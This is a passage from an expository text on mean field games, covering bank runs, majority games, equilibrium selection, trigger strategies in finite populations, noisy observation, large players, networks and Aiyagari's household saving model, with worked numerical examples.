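### A bank run with three solutions

Nutz, San Martin and Tan (2019), in *Convergence to the Mean Field Game Limit*, study $N$ depositors who each decide when to withdraw from a bank. Deposits earn interest at rate $r$, but anyone still in the bank when it fails loses everything. Depositor $i$ expects the bank to fail at rate $Y^i + c\rho^{-i}$, where $Y^i$ is a private signal that never falls over time, $\rho^{-i}$ is the number of other depositors who have left, divided by $N$, and $c$ measures how much withdrawals weaken the bank. The depositor withdraws as soon as this rate reaches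 $r$. Each withdrawal makes the others more inclined to withdraw, which is the opposite of monotonicity.

In the limit, the share $\rho$ of depositors who have left by a given time solves

$$\rho = P(Y \ge r - c\rho) .$$

Suppose that $r$ is 1.5% a year, $c$ is 1%, and signals are normal with mean 1% and standard deviation 0.25%. Let them stay constant until a final date, when everyone withdraws. Before that date, the equation is

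$$\rho = \Phi\big(4(\rho-0.5)\big) ,$$

with solutions near 0.03, 0.5 and 0.97. (Signals in the original model cannot be negative. The normal distribution puts 0.003% of them below zero, but we can replace these with small positive values without affecting the equation, since the threshold $r-c\rho$ is never below 0.5%.)

Whether finite games have equilibria near a solution depends on the slope of the right side, $s = c f(r-c\rho)$, where $f$ is the density of the signals. If another 1 percent of depositors leave, about $s$ percent more want to leave. Nutz and colleagues prove that solutions with $s<1$ are limits of exact equilibria of the finite games. If $s>1$ over some interval of time, no sequence of exact equilibria converges to the solution. When the two sides of the equation touch without crossing, the solution may or may not be a limit, but an arbitrarily small shift in the signals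 removes such cases.

In the example, $s$ is 0.27 at the outer solutions and 1.60 at the middle one. The finite games therefore have equilibria in which about 3% of depositors leave and others in which about 97% do, but no sequence of finite-game equilibria converges to the solution in which half leave.

### Why the middle solution fails

Let $G(k)$ be the number of depositors whose signals are at least $r - ck/N$. In an equilibrium with $k$ withdrawals, $G(k)=k$ because nobody else wants to withdraw, and $G(k-1)=k$ because each depositor who withdrew must want to do so when counting only the other $k-1$.

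Each time $k$ rises by one, the difference $G(k)-k$ can drop by at most one, because $G$ never falls, but it can rise by more. Near an outer solution, the difference goes from positive to negative, so it must equal zero at some $k$, and the first such $k$ satisfies both conditions. Near the middle solution, it goes from negative to positive and can jump over zero.

The two conditions also require that no depositor have a signal between the thresholds for $k-1$ and $k$ withdrawals. These thresholds are $c/N$ apart, so on average about $s$ depositors fall between them, and the probability that none do is about $e^{-s}$. Nutz and colleagues show that the expected number of finite-game equilibria near a solution approaches

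$$\frac{e^{-s}}{|1-s|} .$$

For the middle solution this is 0.34, so in a large game at most about 34% of signal draws allow an equilibrium near one half. The same paper gives a lower bound of 10%. In a simulation with 10,000 players and $s=2$, about 12.5% of draws had such an equilibrium, compared with an upper bound of 13.5%.

A slope above 1 is harmful here because withdrawing is all or nothing. In the one-shot game with $\lambda=2$ and random constants $b_i$, players can adjust their actions by any amount, so the finite game has an exact equilibrium with average action $\bar b/(1-\lambda)$, where $\bar b$ is the average of the constants. That average action converges to the limit solution.

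### How mixtures arise

As in the coin-toss game, players can use a random event that they all observe to choose between equilibria, here those near 0.03 and 0.97. The finite games then approach a random mixture of the two solutions. The middle solution can also appear in a mixture if depositors play an equilibrium near one half whenever their signals allow it and one of the outer equilibria otherwise. In the example, the middle solution's probability in the mixture cannot exceed 34%.

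The signals can produce a mixture even if depositors never coordinate on withdrawing. Nutz and colleagues give an example with $r=c=1$, in which each signal is 0.5 or 2 with equal probability. Depositors with a signal of 2 always leave. The others leave only if at least half of all depositors have a signal of 2. In the limit exactly half do, so the others are indifferent and can stay in equilibrium. In a large finite game, fewer than half have a signal of 2 in about half of all draws, and the others can then stay. In the remaining draws, everyone leaves. Even in the equilibrium with the fewest withdrawals, the share of depositors who leave therefore converges to a random limit, which is 50% or 100% with equal probability. This limit is another weak mean-field equilibrium.

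### A majority game with one finite equilibrium

The bank run has several equilibria both for finite N and in the limit. *On the Convergence Problem in Mean Field Games* (Cecchin, Dai Pra and colleagues, 2018) analyses a game in which only the limit has several equilibria. Each player is at −1 or +1 and switches at random times, at a rate $a$ that the player chooses and that lowers their payoff by $a^2/2$ per unit of time. At the final date T, a player at $x$ receives $mx$, where $m$ is the others' average state, so players want to end up in the majority. For every N, the finite game has exactly one equilibrium in closed-loop strategies.

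In the limit, a final average $M$ is consistent with a starting average $m_0$ if

$$T^2M^3 + T(2-T)M|M| + (1-2T)M = m_0 .$$

If the population starts evenly split, the equation has one solution for T up to 1/2 and three for longer horizons. For T above 2, it has three solutions for any starting split. At T = 2, the equation becomes $4M^3-3M=m_0$. If 55% of players start at +1, then $m_0=0.1$ and the solutions are as follows.

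| Final average | Share at +1 at the end | Average switching cost minus $M^2/2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | 94% | −0.21 |
| −0.03 | 48% | 0.00 |
| −0.85 | 8% | −0.14 |

As $N$ grows, the equilibria of the finite games converge to the first solution. Cecchin and colleagues show that in the finite games' equilibrium, players who agree with the majority never switch, so an initial majority can only grow. A population that starts with most players at +1 therefore cannot follow either of the other two paths, which both cross zero. Away from an even split, the value functions converge at the rate $1/N$ and the players' paths at the rate $1/\sqrt N$.

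The constants in these bounds grow without bound as the starting split approaches even. If 100 players each independently start at +1 with probability 0.55, most start at −1 in about 13% of cases, and that majority then grows instead. With 10,000 players this practically never happens. When the split is exactly even in the limit, the population goes to each side with probability one half in simulations, but Cecchin and colleagues leave the proof open.

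The selected solution also has the lowest value in the last column. Cecchin and colleagues prove that this holds whenever there are three solutions and the initial split is uneven. A game is called a *potential* game if its equilibria are stationary points of a single function like the one in that column. As in the position game, this function counts only half of the players' effect on one another, so it is not the population's average cost.

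### Choosing the cheapest equilibrium

Modellers sometimes choose the equilibrium with the lowest cost for the representative agent. Delarue and Foguen Tchuendom (2018), in *Selection of equilibria in a linear quadratic mean-field game*, compare this rule with two others in a game with three equilibria. One adds common noise, which makes the equilibrium unique, and then lets the noise vanish. The other takes the open-loop equilibrium of the finite game and lets the number of players grow. The lowest-cost rule selects the equilibrium in which the average stays at zero. Both alternatives select each of the other two equilibria with probability one half.

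A simpler game, of a type that Cecchin and Dianetti (2026), in *Convergence for Linear Quadratic Potential Mean Field Games*, also treat, shows why the rules disagree. Players start with an average state of zero and control their speed, subject to individual noise, until time 1. Their cost is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\int_0^1\tfrac12\alpha_t^2\,dt+\tfrac12\big(X_1-h(m)\big)^2\right] ,$$

where $m$ is the final average and the target $h(m)$ equals $4m$, capped at −2 and 2. The best response to a target moves the average halfway to it. Consistency therefore requires $m=h(m)/2$, which has the solutions −1, 0 and 1.

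If $m=0$, the average player neither moves nor misses the target. If $m=1$, the average player moves by 1 and misses the target by 1, at a cost of $\tfrac12+\tfrac12=1$. Individual noise adds the same cost in all three equilibria, so $m=0$ has the lowest total cost.

The finite game behaves differently. Cecchin and Dianetti prove that the players' average state in equilibrium moves as if a single controller were steering it. Apart from a term of order $1/N$, this controller minimises the expected value of

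$$\int_0^1\tfrac12\beta_t^2\,dt+\tfrac12m^2-H(m) ,$$

where $\beta$ is the average speed and $H$ is the integral of $h$ from 0 to $m$. The controller faces noise of size $\sigma/\sqrt N$, which is what remains of the individual shocks after averaging. As N grows, the average must approach a minimiser of this function. With constant speed, its value is 0 at $m=0$ and −0.5 at $m=\pm1$, so the finite games rule out zero. By symmetry, the average goes to each side with probability one half. (The theorem needs a smooth $h$, but rounding its corners slightly changes none of these solutions.)

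The tie disappears when the average starts away from zero. If it starts at 0.1, the three solutions end at 1.05, −0.05 and −0.95. The finite games then approach 1.05 with certainty, but the lowest-cost rule still selects the middle solution, which ends at −0.05.

Delarue and Foguen Tchuendom give a general reason to distrust the lowest-cost rule. In the limit, adding a function of $m$ alone to everyone's cost changes no best response, because the representative agent cannot affect $m$, but it can change which equilibrium has the lowest cost. In the example with a start at zero, adding $-2m^2$ lowers the cost at $m=\pm1$ from 1 to −1 and leaves the cost at zero unchanged, so the rule would select the outer equilibria.

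Cecchin and Dianetti show that, in a class of linear-quadratic potential games with any number of state variables, the finite games approach a single solution for almost every starting average. *Selection by vanishing common noise for potential finite state mean field games* uses vanishing common noise to rule out equilibria that don't minimise the associated control problem. Cecchin and Dianetti say the general question of which mean-field equilibria are informative about finite games is largely open.

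### What a mean-field equilibrium predicts

Every solution in these examples gives an approximate Nash equilibrium for large N, including those that are not limits of exact equilibria. Nutz and colleagues conclude that such solutions are questionable as descriptions of large finite games. One could object that real players don't optimise exactly, so an approximate equilibrium might be a good enough prediction.

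This defence is weak for the middle solution of the bank run. Suppose 10,000 depositors follow its rule and withdraw if their signal is at least 1%. The share who leave is typically half a percentage point away from 50%. If 50.5% leave, another 0.8% soon want to follow, then another 1.3%, then another 2%, until about 97% have left. The first of these depositors would lose very little by staying, so the rule gives an approximate equilibrium. But the outcome lasts only if depositors ignore small gains, and those gains grow as others leave.

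Ruling out the middle solution leaves two predictions, 3% and 97%, because both are limits of exact equilibria. Adding depositors doesn't determine which one occurs, so the analyst needs evidence about what depositors expect one another to do.

In the majority game, the finite equilibrium is unique, but the prediction is very sensitive to the starting average. With T = 2, moving the starting average from −0.01 to 0.01 moves the final average from −0.87 to 0.87. An analyst who cannot measure the initial split that precisely can predict a large majority, but not which side it will be on.

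## Dynamic games in which a small player still matters

In a dynamic game, a large finite population can sustain behaviour that is impossible in the limit, even when payoffs vary smoothly with the average. *When Are Agents Negligible?* (Levine and Pesendorfer, 1995) treats this as a paradox. One player among N changes the average by only about 1/N, but if the others see that player's action and react, together they can change the average substantially.

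One of their examples is a monopolist who sells a durable good. With finitely many buyers, the seller can refuse to cut the price until the most eager buyer has bought, so that buyer has no reason to wait. With a continuum of buyers, one buyer's refusal to buy doesn't delay the price cut, so every buyer can wait for it. Corporate takeovers and government promises about future policy raise similar problems.

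### Contributing only while everyone else does

*Meanfield approximation of forward-looking population dynamics* (Iijima and Oyama, 2025) gives an example that we can solve by hand. Each of N group members leaves at a random time, at rate 1, and is replaced by a newcomer, who decides on arrival, once and for all, whether to contribute to a public good. If a share $x$ of the group contributes, a free rider receives $x$ per unit of time and a contributor receives $x - c$. Players discount the future at rate $r$, and payoffs are scaled so that a constant flow of 1 is worth 1.

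In the continuum, a newcomer cannot affect $x$, and free riding saves $c$, so nobody contributes.

Now suppose the group is finite and newcomers see exactly how many members contribute. A newcomer contributes if everyone else does, and otherwise free rides. Consider a newcomer who finds everyone contributing.

1. Contributing keeps the share at 1 and yields $1-c$.
2. Free riding lowers the share to $1-1/N$, and every later newcomer then free rides too. The remaining contributors leave at rate 1, so the expected share after a time $t$ is $(1-1/N)e^{-t}$. The free rider gets
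$$(1+r)\int_0^\infty e^{-(1+r)t}\Big(1-\frac1N\Big)e^{-t}\,dt = \frac{1+r}{2+r}\Big(1-\frac1N\Big) .$$
The exponent $1+r$ combines discounting with the chance that the free rider has already left.

Contributing is therefore optimal if

$$c \le \frac{1}{2+r} + \frac{1+r}{(2+r)N} .$$

If $c$ is below $1/(2+r)$, contribution survives in every group above a certain size. In very small groups, a newcomer may get back at least as much as it gives up by contributing, in which case the threat to stop contributing is not credible. With $r = 0.5$ and $c = 0.3$, the payoffs are as follows.

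| Group size | Contributing | Free riding |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| 1,000 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| continuum, if the others contribute | 0.70 | 1.00 |

As N grows, the free rider's payoff approaches 0.60, but in the continuum limit it is 1. The finite game also has an equilibrium in which everyone free rides and gets a payoff of 0. This is the only equilibrium of the limit game, so the finite game's equilibrium with a payoff of 0.70 is lost in the limit.

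A plan to cooperate until someone deviates, and then to punish, is a *trigger strategy*. This one is fragile. Suppose that each newcomer has a small probability $p$ of being someone who never contributes. Such people arrive at a rate of about $Np$, so contributions in a large group will soon collapse anyway, and a free rider has less to lose. Adding this risk to the calculation changes the condition, for large N, to

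$$c \le \frac{1+r}{(2+r)(1+r+Np)} .$$

With $p = 0.001$ and the same $r$ and $c$, the strategy works only in groups of up to about 500. A rule that allowed a few free riders would not solve the problem, because newcomers would then want to be among those few.

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, prove a more general result about players who may always take the same action. Under a smoothness condition on the number of such players, cooperation is impossible in a large population that plays the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly in anonymous random pairs. Their sequel, *Bad Apples in Symmetric Repeated Games* (2022), drops the assumption of anonymity. If some players may never contribute, large populations cannot sustain voluntary contributions to public goods, even with monetary rewards for individual contributors.

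### Retaliation in games with states

In *Discrete Mean Field Games*, Doncel, Gast and Gaujal (2019) construct trigger strategies in a mean-field version of the prisoner's dilemma. Each player's state is "cooperate" or "defect", and players can revise it one at a time. If a share $m_D$ of the population defects, a defector loses $2m_D$ per unit of time and a cooperator loses $1+2m_D$. Defecting always reduces this loss by 1, so everyone defects in the only mean-field equilibrium.

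In the finite game, suppose players cooperate as long as everybody does and otherwise defect. With a discount rate of $\beta$, each player loses $1/\beta$ in total by continuing to cooperate. A player who defects leads others to defect in turn, and loses at least $2/(\beta(1+\beta))$ when $N$ is large. This is more than $1/\beta$ if $\beta<1$, so cooperation is then an equilibrium for every large $N$.

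This strategy fails when players know the final date. They have nothing to lose by defecting at the end, and the same reasoning then leads them to defect at every earlier stage. Doncel and colleagues restore cooperation by adding a third action, "punish". Everyone defecting and everyone punishing are now both equilibria of the one-shot game, with costs of 2 and 3 respectively. Players can therefore cooperate at first, then defect until the end if nobody has deviated, or punish until the end if someone has. If the horizon is long enough, this is an equilibrium of the finite game. In the limit game nobody ever cooperates, because some other action always has a lower cost.

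Repeated games have even more equilibria of this kind. By the *folk theorem*, sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any outcome that all of them prefer to the one-shot equilibrium. In another example from Doncel and colleagues, each player gets 1 per round if all defect and 2 if all cooperate, while a lone defector among very many cooperators gets almost 3. Players may agree to defect for $k$ rounds and then cooperate, but defect forever if anyone deviates. With a discount factor of at least 1/2, this is an equilibrium for every $k$ and every $N$. None of these strategies is an equilibrium in the continuum, where a lone defector gets 3 in every later round because the others never react.

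The same paper also proves a positive result for strategies that depend only on time and the player's own state. As N grows, every sequence of equilibria in such strategies has a subsequence that converges to a mean-field equilibrium. Players using these strategies do not react to the population's actual state, so a deviation cannot trigger retaliation.

### Can anyone see one player in a continuum?

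Fudenberg and Levine (1988), in *Open-loop and closed-loop equilibria in dynamic games with many players*, asked when small players can ignore other players' reactions to their deviations. If they can, open-loop and closed-loop equilibria are approximately the same. Fudenberg and Levine gave an example of a two-stage game with a continuum of players in which the two kinds of equilibrium differ.

Wiszniewska-Matyszkiel objects that players in this example observe the past action of every individual, which contradicts the reason for using a continuum. In her model, players see the time, their own state and a global state that depends only on aggregates. One player's deviation leaves the global state unchanged, so the other players cannot react to it. She proves that open-loop and closed-loop equilibria are then equivalent in a large class of deterministic discrete-time games.

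The objection is a fair rule for building continuum models, but the finite equilibria still exist. If a thousand fishermen can all read a public register of one another's catches, they can play trigger strategies. An analyst who assumes a continuum with only aggregate information leaves out information about individuals that matters in the actual game.

### How noisy observation restores negligibility

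In Iijima and Oyama's main model, newcomers see only a noisy signal of the share of members who contribute. For example, a newcomer might see the choices of ten randomly drawn members. A change of $x$ in the share can change the probabilities of the signals by at most a constant times $x$.

Suppose that newcomers contribute only if all ten members in their sample do. One free rider among N appears in a sample with a probability of only about 10/N. Free riding still spreads, because each newcomer who notices it also free rides, and later newcomers may notice them. But the spread takes longer in a larger group. The mean-field equation for this rule is

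$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x^{10} - x .$$

If the group starts with one free rider, the share of free riders reaches one half after 1.2 units of time in a group of a thousand and after 2.0 in a group of a million. When newcomers see everyone, it reaches one half after 0.7 units in both groups. The first free rider has probably left before the collapse. With $r = 0.5$, the free rider's expected payoff is about 0.80 in the smaller group and 0.94 in the larger one. Contributing yields at most 0.70, so the rule is no longer an equilibrium.

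Iijima and Oyama prove that this happens under every strategy. For any tolerance $\varepsilon$ and horizon $T$, the probability that the population strays from its mean-field path by $\varepsilon$ or more before time $T$ is at most $e^{-CN}$ once $N$ is large enough. The constant $C$ is the same for all strategies, which matters because the equilibrium strategies change with $N$ and may grow in number.

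In every equilibrium of a large enough group, each newcomer's action is therefore within $\varepsilon$ of optimal for someone who ignores their own effect on the population. Such a person gains $c$ by free riding, so nobody contributes once $\varepsilon$ is below $c$. Under a further condition on beliefs, every equilibrium of the large finite game is an approximate equilibrium of the limit game, and vice versa.

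Random shocks to payoffs would not have the same effect. They smooth the behaviour of short-sighted players, but if the shocks are small, forward-looking players who see the population exactly can still coordinate on a sharp threshold.

### Noise that shrinks as the population grows

In many games, the noise in an observed average shrinks as N grows because individual errors cancel. Pesendorfer and Levine (1992), in an earlier version of *When are Agents Negligible?*, say that this noise must disappear as the number of players increases, "but not too rapidly". It must disappear because players in a large finite game would otherwise know less than players in a continuum who see the average exactly. But if it disappears too quickly, a single player's deviation becomes visible.

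The noise has to be large compared with 1/N, the size of one player's effect. Suppose that everyone sees the average plus a normal error with standard deviation $s$. A deviation that shifts the average by 1/N can change the probability of any given reaction by at most

$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{2Ns}\right) - 1 ,$$

where $\Phi$ is again the standard normal distribution function.

| Standard deviation of the noise | N = 100 | N = 10,000 |
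|---|---|---|
| $1/\sqrt N$ | 4% | 0.4% |
| $1/N$ | 38% | 38% |
| $1/N^2$ | 100% | 100% |

Averaging independent individual errors leaves noise of order $1/\sqrt N$, which is enough to hide one player's deviation when N is large. A census that counts everyone almost perfectly may leave too little noise to hide it.

Results of this kind go back to work on repeated games by Green (1980) and Sabourian (1990, *Anonymous repeated games with a large number of players and random outcomes*). Both assumed that the distribution of public signals varies continuously with the distribution of actions. Sabourian showed that, under some further assumptions, play in any subgame-perfect equilibrium (one that remains an equilibrium after every history) is an approximate Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game. This result does not apply to the trigger strategies above because players see the population exactly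 and respond abruptly when one person deviates.

### Patience and the kind of punishment

A small chance of setting off a punishment can still deter players who care enough about the future. Green and Sabourian held the discount factor $\delta$ fixed while N grew. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, let patience, population size and the quality of information vary together, in games where noise affects the outcome of each player's action. They measure information by the *channel capacity* $C$, the largest expected reduction in uncertainty about these outcomes that the players' signals can provide. If

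$$\frac{(1-\delta)N}{C}$$

is large, players behave almost as if they cared only about the present.

Random inspections show where this ratio comes from. If inspectors check M of the N players each period, a repeat offender waits N/M periods on average for the first inspection. The threat of inspection deters the offender only if they care about payoffs that far ahead. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that cooperation is possible if $(1-\delta)N\log(N)/M$ is small, which leaves only a small gap between this condition and the one under which cooperation is impossible.

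This assumes that the group can punish the offender alone. Collective punishments, such as price wars, cannot sustain cooperation if $(1-\delta)\exp(N^{1-\rho})$ is large for some $\rho>0$, so the patience they require grows almost exponentially with the number of players. As an example of individual punishment, Sugaya and Wolitzky describe Quebec's maple syrup cartel, which monitors the sales of each of its more than 7,000 producers and impounds the syrup of those who break the rules.

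In a mean field game, players affect one another only through the population's distribution, so they cannot punish one player without also hurting others. This helps explain why modest noise is enough to make a single player negligible in such a game. A mean-field model of the syrup cartel that left out the individual penalties would wrongly predict that every producer oversells.

### Why the convergence theorems still hold

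These examples do not contradict the theorems on convergence to the mean field game, because the theorems restrict either how players can react or what they can infer. Players do not react to another player's deviation when their strategies are open-loop or depend only on time and their own state.

Lacker's closed-loop theorem is surprising because it covers discontinuous strategies, including trigger strategies, though it requires independent Brownian noise in each player's state, bounded dynamics and a finite horizon. Under these conditions, a deviation changes the probabilities of paths, but players can't be certain from any path that someone deviated.

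A rule that reacts to suspicious paths will sometimes trigger false alarms, and more often when there are more players. Suppose that a deviation raises a player's final state by one standard deviation of its noise, and that everyone switches to punishment if any player's state exceeds a cutoff. To keep the probability of a false alarm at 5% with 100 players, the cutoff must be about 3.3 standard deviations above the mean. A deviator then has a 1.1% chance of exceeding it. With 10,000 players, the cutoff must be higher, and this chance falls to 0.03%.

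The public-good example has randomness too, but only in when people leave and arrive. Their choices are in plain view.

### How a little noise selects an equilibrium

Noisy observation can also reduce the number of equilibria in coordination games. Suppose newcomers arrive as before, but choose between a safe action with payoff $c$ and a risky one whose payoff is the share $x$ of the population that has chosen it. For example, they might choose between a safe job and a new industry that becomes more productive as it grows.

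If newcomers see $x$ exactly, many equilibria exist. Suppose $r = 0.1$ and $c = 0.6$. In groups of 11 or more, choosing the risky action only when $x$ has reached a given threshold is an equilibrium for any threshold between 24% and 100%. It is also an equilibrium for everyone to always choose the safe action.

With a little noise, only the safe equilibrium remains in a large population. A newcomer whose signal is exactly at a threshold $z$ doesn't know whether the true share is slightly above or below the point at which the population tips. Iijima and Oyama show that the probability of being above it is about $1-z$. If the share is above that point, it climbs from $z$ towards 1, and otherwise it falls towards 0. If the newcomer is patient, averaging over both paths gives every share between 0 and 1 equal weight. The risky action is then worth about 1/2, which is less than the 0.6 from playing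 safe. So no threshold can be an equilibrium, and everyone plays safe, even though all would get 1 if everyone took the risk.

The general rule for sufficiently patient players is to choose the action that is best when all shares are equally likely. This rule holds if the population becomes large before the noise becomes small. In a group of fixed size, small enough noise brings back exact observation and the many equilibria that come with it.

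### One large player among many small ones

So far every player has had the same weight. If one player's weight doesn't shrink as N grows, that player remains influential whatever the others can observe. Chang, Firoozi and Benatia (2023), in *Large Banks and Systemic Risk*, add such a player to the bank-lending game. The large bank has log-reserve $X^0$ and relative size $G$. Interbank lending pulls each small bank towards the weighted average

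$$(1-G)\bar X_t + G X^0_t$$

at speed $a$, where $\bar X$ is the average of the small banks. It pulls the large bank towards $\bar X$ at speed $aG$.

The large bank's own shocks do not average out. Suppose all banks start at zero and do not trade with the central bank, with $a = 5$, $G = 0.2$ and a shock of size 1 to the large bank. At time 1, the average reserve of infinitely many small banks has a standard deviation of 0.31. Without the large bank and common noise, this average would stay at zero.

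The limit problem therefore needs two decision-makers. The representative small bank takes the large bank's reserve and the small banks' average $m$ as given. For the small banks, the large bank's shocks act like common noise, so the consistency condition is conditional on those shocks. The large bank must instead treat $m$ as a second state variable, because its borrowing changes its own reserve, which in turn changes $m$.

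In simulations by Chang and colleagues, a large bank makes the system more stable if it isn't too large, but its default can sharply raise the risk of a systemic event.

A large player could also bring back retaliation by watching the small players and rewarding or punishing each of them individually. Fudenberg, Levine and Pesendorfer (1998), in *When Are Nonanonymous Players Negligible?*, give conditions that prevent this. If others observe each small player's action with noise, and the number of actions open to the large player stays bounded as N grows, the equilibria converge to those of the game with a continuum of small players. Without the bound, the large player could have a separate response for every small player.

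### Players linked in a sparse network

Equal weighting also fails when each player interacts with only a few others. In one example, the players of the earlier one-shot game, with random constants $b_i$ and quadratic losses, are arranged in a large ring. Everyone knows all the constants, and each player responds only to the average action of its two neighbours.

With $\lambda = 0.5$, raising one player's constant by 1 raises that player's action by 1.15, each neighbour's by 0.31 and that of each player two places away by 0.08, however long the ring is. If everyone responded to the whole population, the same change would raise every other player's action by only about 1/N. The total effect is 2 in both cases, so the mean-field solution still gives the right population average, but it gives the wrong distribution. On the ring, actions have a variance of 1.54 rather than 1, and neighbours'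 actions have a correlation of 0.5 rather than 0.

The mean-field strategies are also not an approximate equilibrium whose error vanishes as N grows. If everyone on the ring uses them, a player who knows the neighbours' constants can gain 0.0625 by deviating, whatever the value of N. With 100 players who respond to the whole population, the gain is 0.00125.

The number of links per player has to be large. With $d$ independent neighbours, the error in their average is of order $1/\sqrt d$, regardless of the total number of players. If $d$ grows with $N$ and the links are spread evenly, the population average is again a good approximation. Lacker notes that researchers have adapted the master-equation method to interactions governed by random graphs.

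If $d$ stays small, the limit problem must include the network. It describes a player together with its neighbours, their neighbours and so on, and the consistency condition applies to the joint distribution of linked players' states. This problem is much larger than the one for a single representative agent.

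## Use in economic models of households and firms

Economists use both parts of the mean-field argument under other names. Price-taking is the assumption that a single player is negligible, since a household treats the interest rate as fixed because its own saving hardly moves it. The consistency condition is market clearing, which requires the capital households supply at that interest rate to equal the capital firms want to use.

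Standard models of households have a continuum of agents from the outset. For firms, some economists instead start with a finite industry and prove that the simpler mean-field problem approximates it.

### Households that save against bad luck

In the model of Aiyagari (1994), in *Uninsured Idiosyncratic Risk and Aggregate Saving*, households' earnings rise and fall at random and nobody can buy insurance against this. Households can only build up savings in good years and run them down in bad ones. A household with wealth $a$ that supplies $l$ units of labour chooses its consumption $c$ and next year's wealth $a'$ subject to

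$$c + a' = wl + (1+r)a , \qquad a' \ge -b ,$$

where $w$ is the wage, $r$ the interest rate and $b$ the most it can borrow. It maximises the expected utility of consumption over an infinite horizon, with a discount factor of $\beta$ per year.

There is a continuum of such households and no common noise, so we can look for an equilibrium in which prices stay constant.

1. Guess an interest rate $r$. Competitive firms use capital up to the point where its marginal product equals $r$ plus the rate of depreciation. This determines both the capital they want, $K(r)$, and the wage.
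2. Solve one household's problem at these prices. The solution is a rule that gives $a'$ for each combination of wealth and labour.
3. Apply the rule to the whole population until the distribution of wealth stops changing. Individual households keep moving up and down within it.
4. Compare average wealth with $K(r)$. If households hold more than firms want, guess a lower interest rate and start again.

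Step 2 is the representative agent's problem, and steps 3 and 4 impose consistency. The distribution affects prices only through its mean.

The market can reach equilibrium only at an interest rate $r$ below $1/\beta - 1$. If $r$ equaled $1/\beta - 1$, a household without risk would choose to keep its wealth constant. Risk gives households an extra reason to save, and their average wealth grows without limit as $r$ approaches $1/\beta - 1$.

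### A version that can be solved by hand

Suppose each household alternates between good and bad periods, with half the households in a good period at any time. A household supplies one unit of labour in a good period. In a bad period, it supplies 0.25 units with probability 0.8 and none with probability 0.2. Households have logarithmic utility and a discount factor of 0.9, and they cannot borrow. Capital lasts one period and earns a quarter of output, and wages make up the rest.

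At the equilibrium prices, households in a bad period do best to spend everything they have. A household in a good period saves an amount $s$. Let $R$ be what it gets back per unit saved, and $e$ its labour in the following bad period. One more unit of saving costs as much utility today as it brings tomorrow if

$$\frac{1}{w-s} = 0.9\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{R}{Rs+we}\right] .$$

The wealth distribution then has two points, since half the households own $s$ and half own nothing. Average labour is 0.6, so wages come to $0.6w$ per household and capital income to a third of that, $0.2w$. Only half the households receive capital income, so market clearing requires $Rs = 0.4w$. Multiplying the saving condition by $s$ and inserting this gives

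$$\frac{s}{w-s} = 0.9\left(0.2 + 0.8\cdot\frac{0.4}{0.65}\right) \approx 0.623 .$$

Households in a good period therefore save 38% of their wage, and $R$ is about 1.042. They consume $0.62w$ in a good period and either $0.40w$ or $0.65w$ in a bad one.

| What households face | Return on capital | Capital compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|
| Full insurance and free borrowing | 11.1% | |
| No borrowing, but certain labour of 0.2 in bad periods | 6.7% | +5.6% |
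| No borrowing and random labour in bad periods | 4.2% | +8.9% |

The last row adds only risk to the second, so it isolates *precautionary saving*.

In the working-paper version of *Uninsured Idiosyncratic Risk and Aggregate Saving*, Aiyagari found that precautionary saving raises the share of output that an economy saves by less than three percentage points for plausible parameters. The increase could be 7 to 14 points if earnings are very variable and persistent.

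To translate these figures into interest rates, we can use Aiyagari's capital share of 0.36, depreciation of 8% a year and discount factor of 0.96. With full insurance, the interest rate is 4.2% and the economy saves 23.7% of output. Raising the saving rate by three percentage points would lower the interest rate to 2.8%, and raising it by 14 points instead would make the interest rate slightly negative.

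Aiyagari assumes a continuum of households and does not derive it from a finite game. The assumption looks harmless here. In the hand-solved version with 100 million households, if one household raises its saving by 10%, the return $R$ falls by less than two parts in a billion. Random variation in how many households can work changes total labour by about 0.001%.

### The same model as a mean field game

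Aiyagari's model fits the backward and forward equations closely. Achdou, Han, Lasry and colleagues (2022), in *Income and Wealth Distribution in Macroeconomics*, write it in continuous time. Suppose that labour takes one of two values, $z_1 < z_2$, and that a household leaves state $j$ for the other state, $k$, at the rate $\lambda_j$. With a discount rate of $\rho$, the household's value function satisfies

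$$\rho v_j(a) = \max_c\left\{u(c) + v_j'(a)\,(wz_j + ra - c)\right\} + \lambda_j\left[v_k(a) - v_j(a)\right] .$$

The bracket after $v_j'$ is the rate at which the household saves, and the last term is the expected change in value from a change in labour. Let $s_j(a)$ now be the optimal rate of saving. The density $g_j$ of households in state $j$ satisfies

$$0 = -\frac{d}{da}\left[s_j(a)\,g_j(a)\right] - \lambda_j g_j(a) + \lambda_k g_k(a) ,$$

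and the capital market clears if average wealth equals $K(r)$. Time does not appear because the equilibrium is stationary.

The continuous-time form saves computation. On a grid of wealth levels, the value equation contains a matrix of the rates at which households move between grid points. Swapping the rows and columns of this matrix gives the equation for the distribution, so most of the computation needed for the distribution is already done once the value equation is solved.

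In the model, a low-earning household at a small distance $x$ above the borrowing limit runs down its wealth at a speed proportional to $\sqrt x$. It therefore reaches the limit in finite time, whereas at a speed proportional to $x$ it would approach the limit without ever reaching it. As a result, a positive share of households sit exactly at the limit. These households have no savings to draw on and spend small gains in income at once.

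More than one interest rate might clear the market, because a higher rate also makes savers richer and could lead them to save less. Achdou and colleagues prove that the stationary equilibrium is unique if households cannot borrow and are willing enough to shift consumption over time (an intertemporal elasticity of substitution of at least one). Although Lasry and Lions are co-authors, the paper assumes a continuum of households from the start, as Aiyagari does.

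### When one household is enough

In the first row of the earlier table, we could replace the whole population with a single household that supplies 0.6 units of labour in every period. With full insurance, each household consumes a fixed share of total consumption, whatever happens to its earnings. Total consumption is constant, so households save only until the return $R$ falls to $1/\beta$. Who owns the capital affects each household's share but not the return.

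Many households can also be reduced to one without full insurance. If all households save the same fraction of each extra unit of wealth, total saving depends only on total wealth, not on how it is distributed. This is close to the aggregation conditions that justify using a representative consumer. Households in Aiyagari's model approximately meet the condition when they are well above the borrowing limit, because their savings already protect them from most bad luck. Near the limit, they save much less of each extra unit.

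A model with one household cannot include asset trade between households, even if its aggregates are nearly right. Aiyagari found that asset markets are quite important to individuals for smoothing consumption.

### Forecasting prices from average capital

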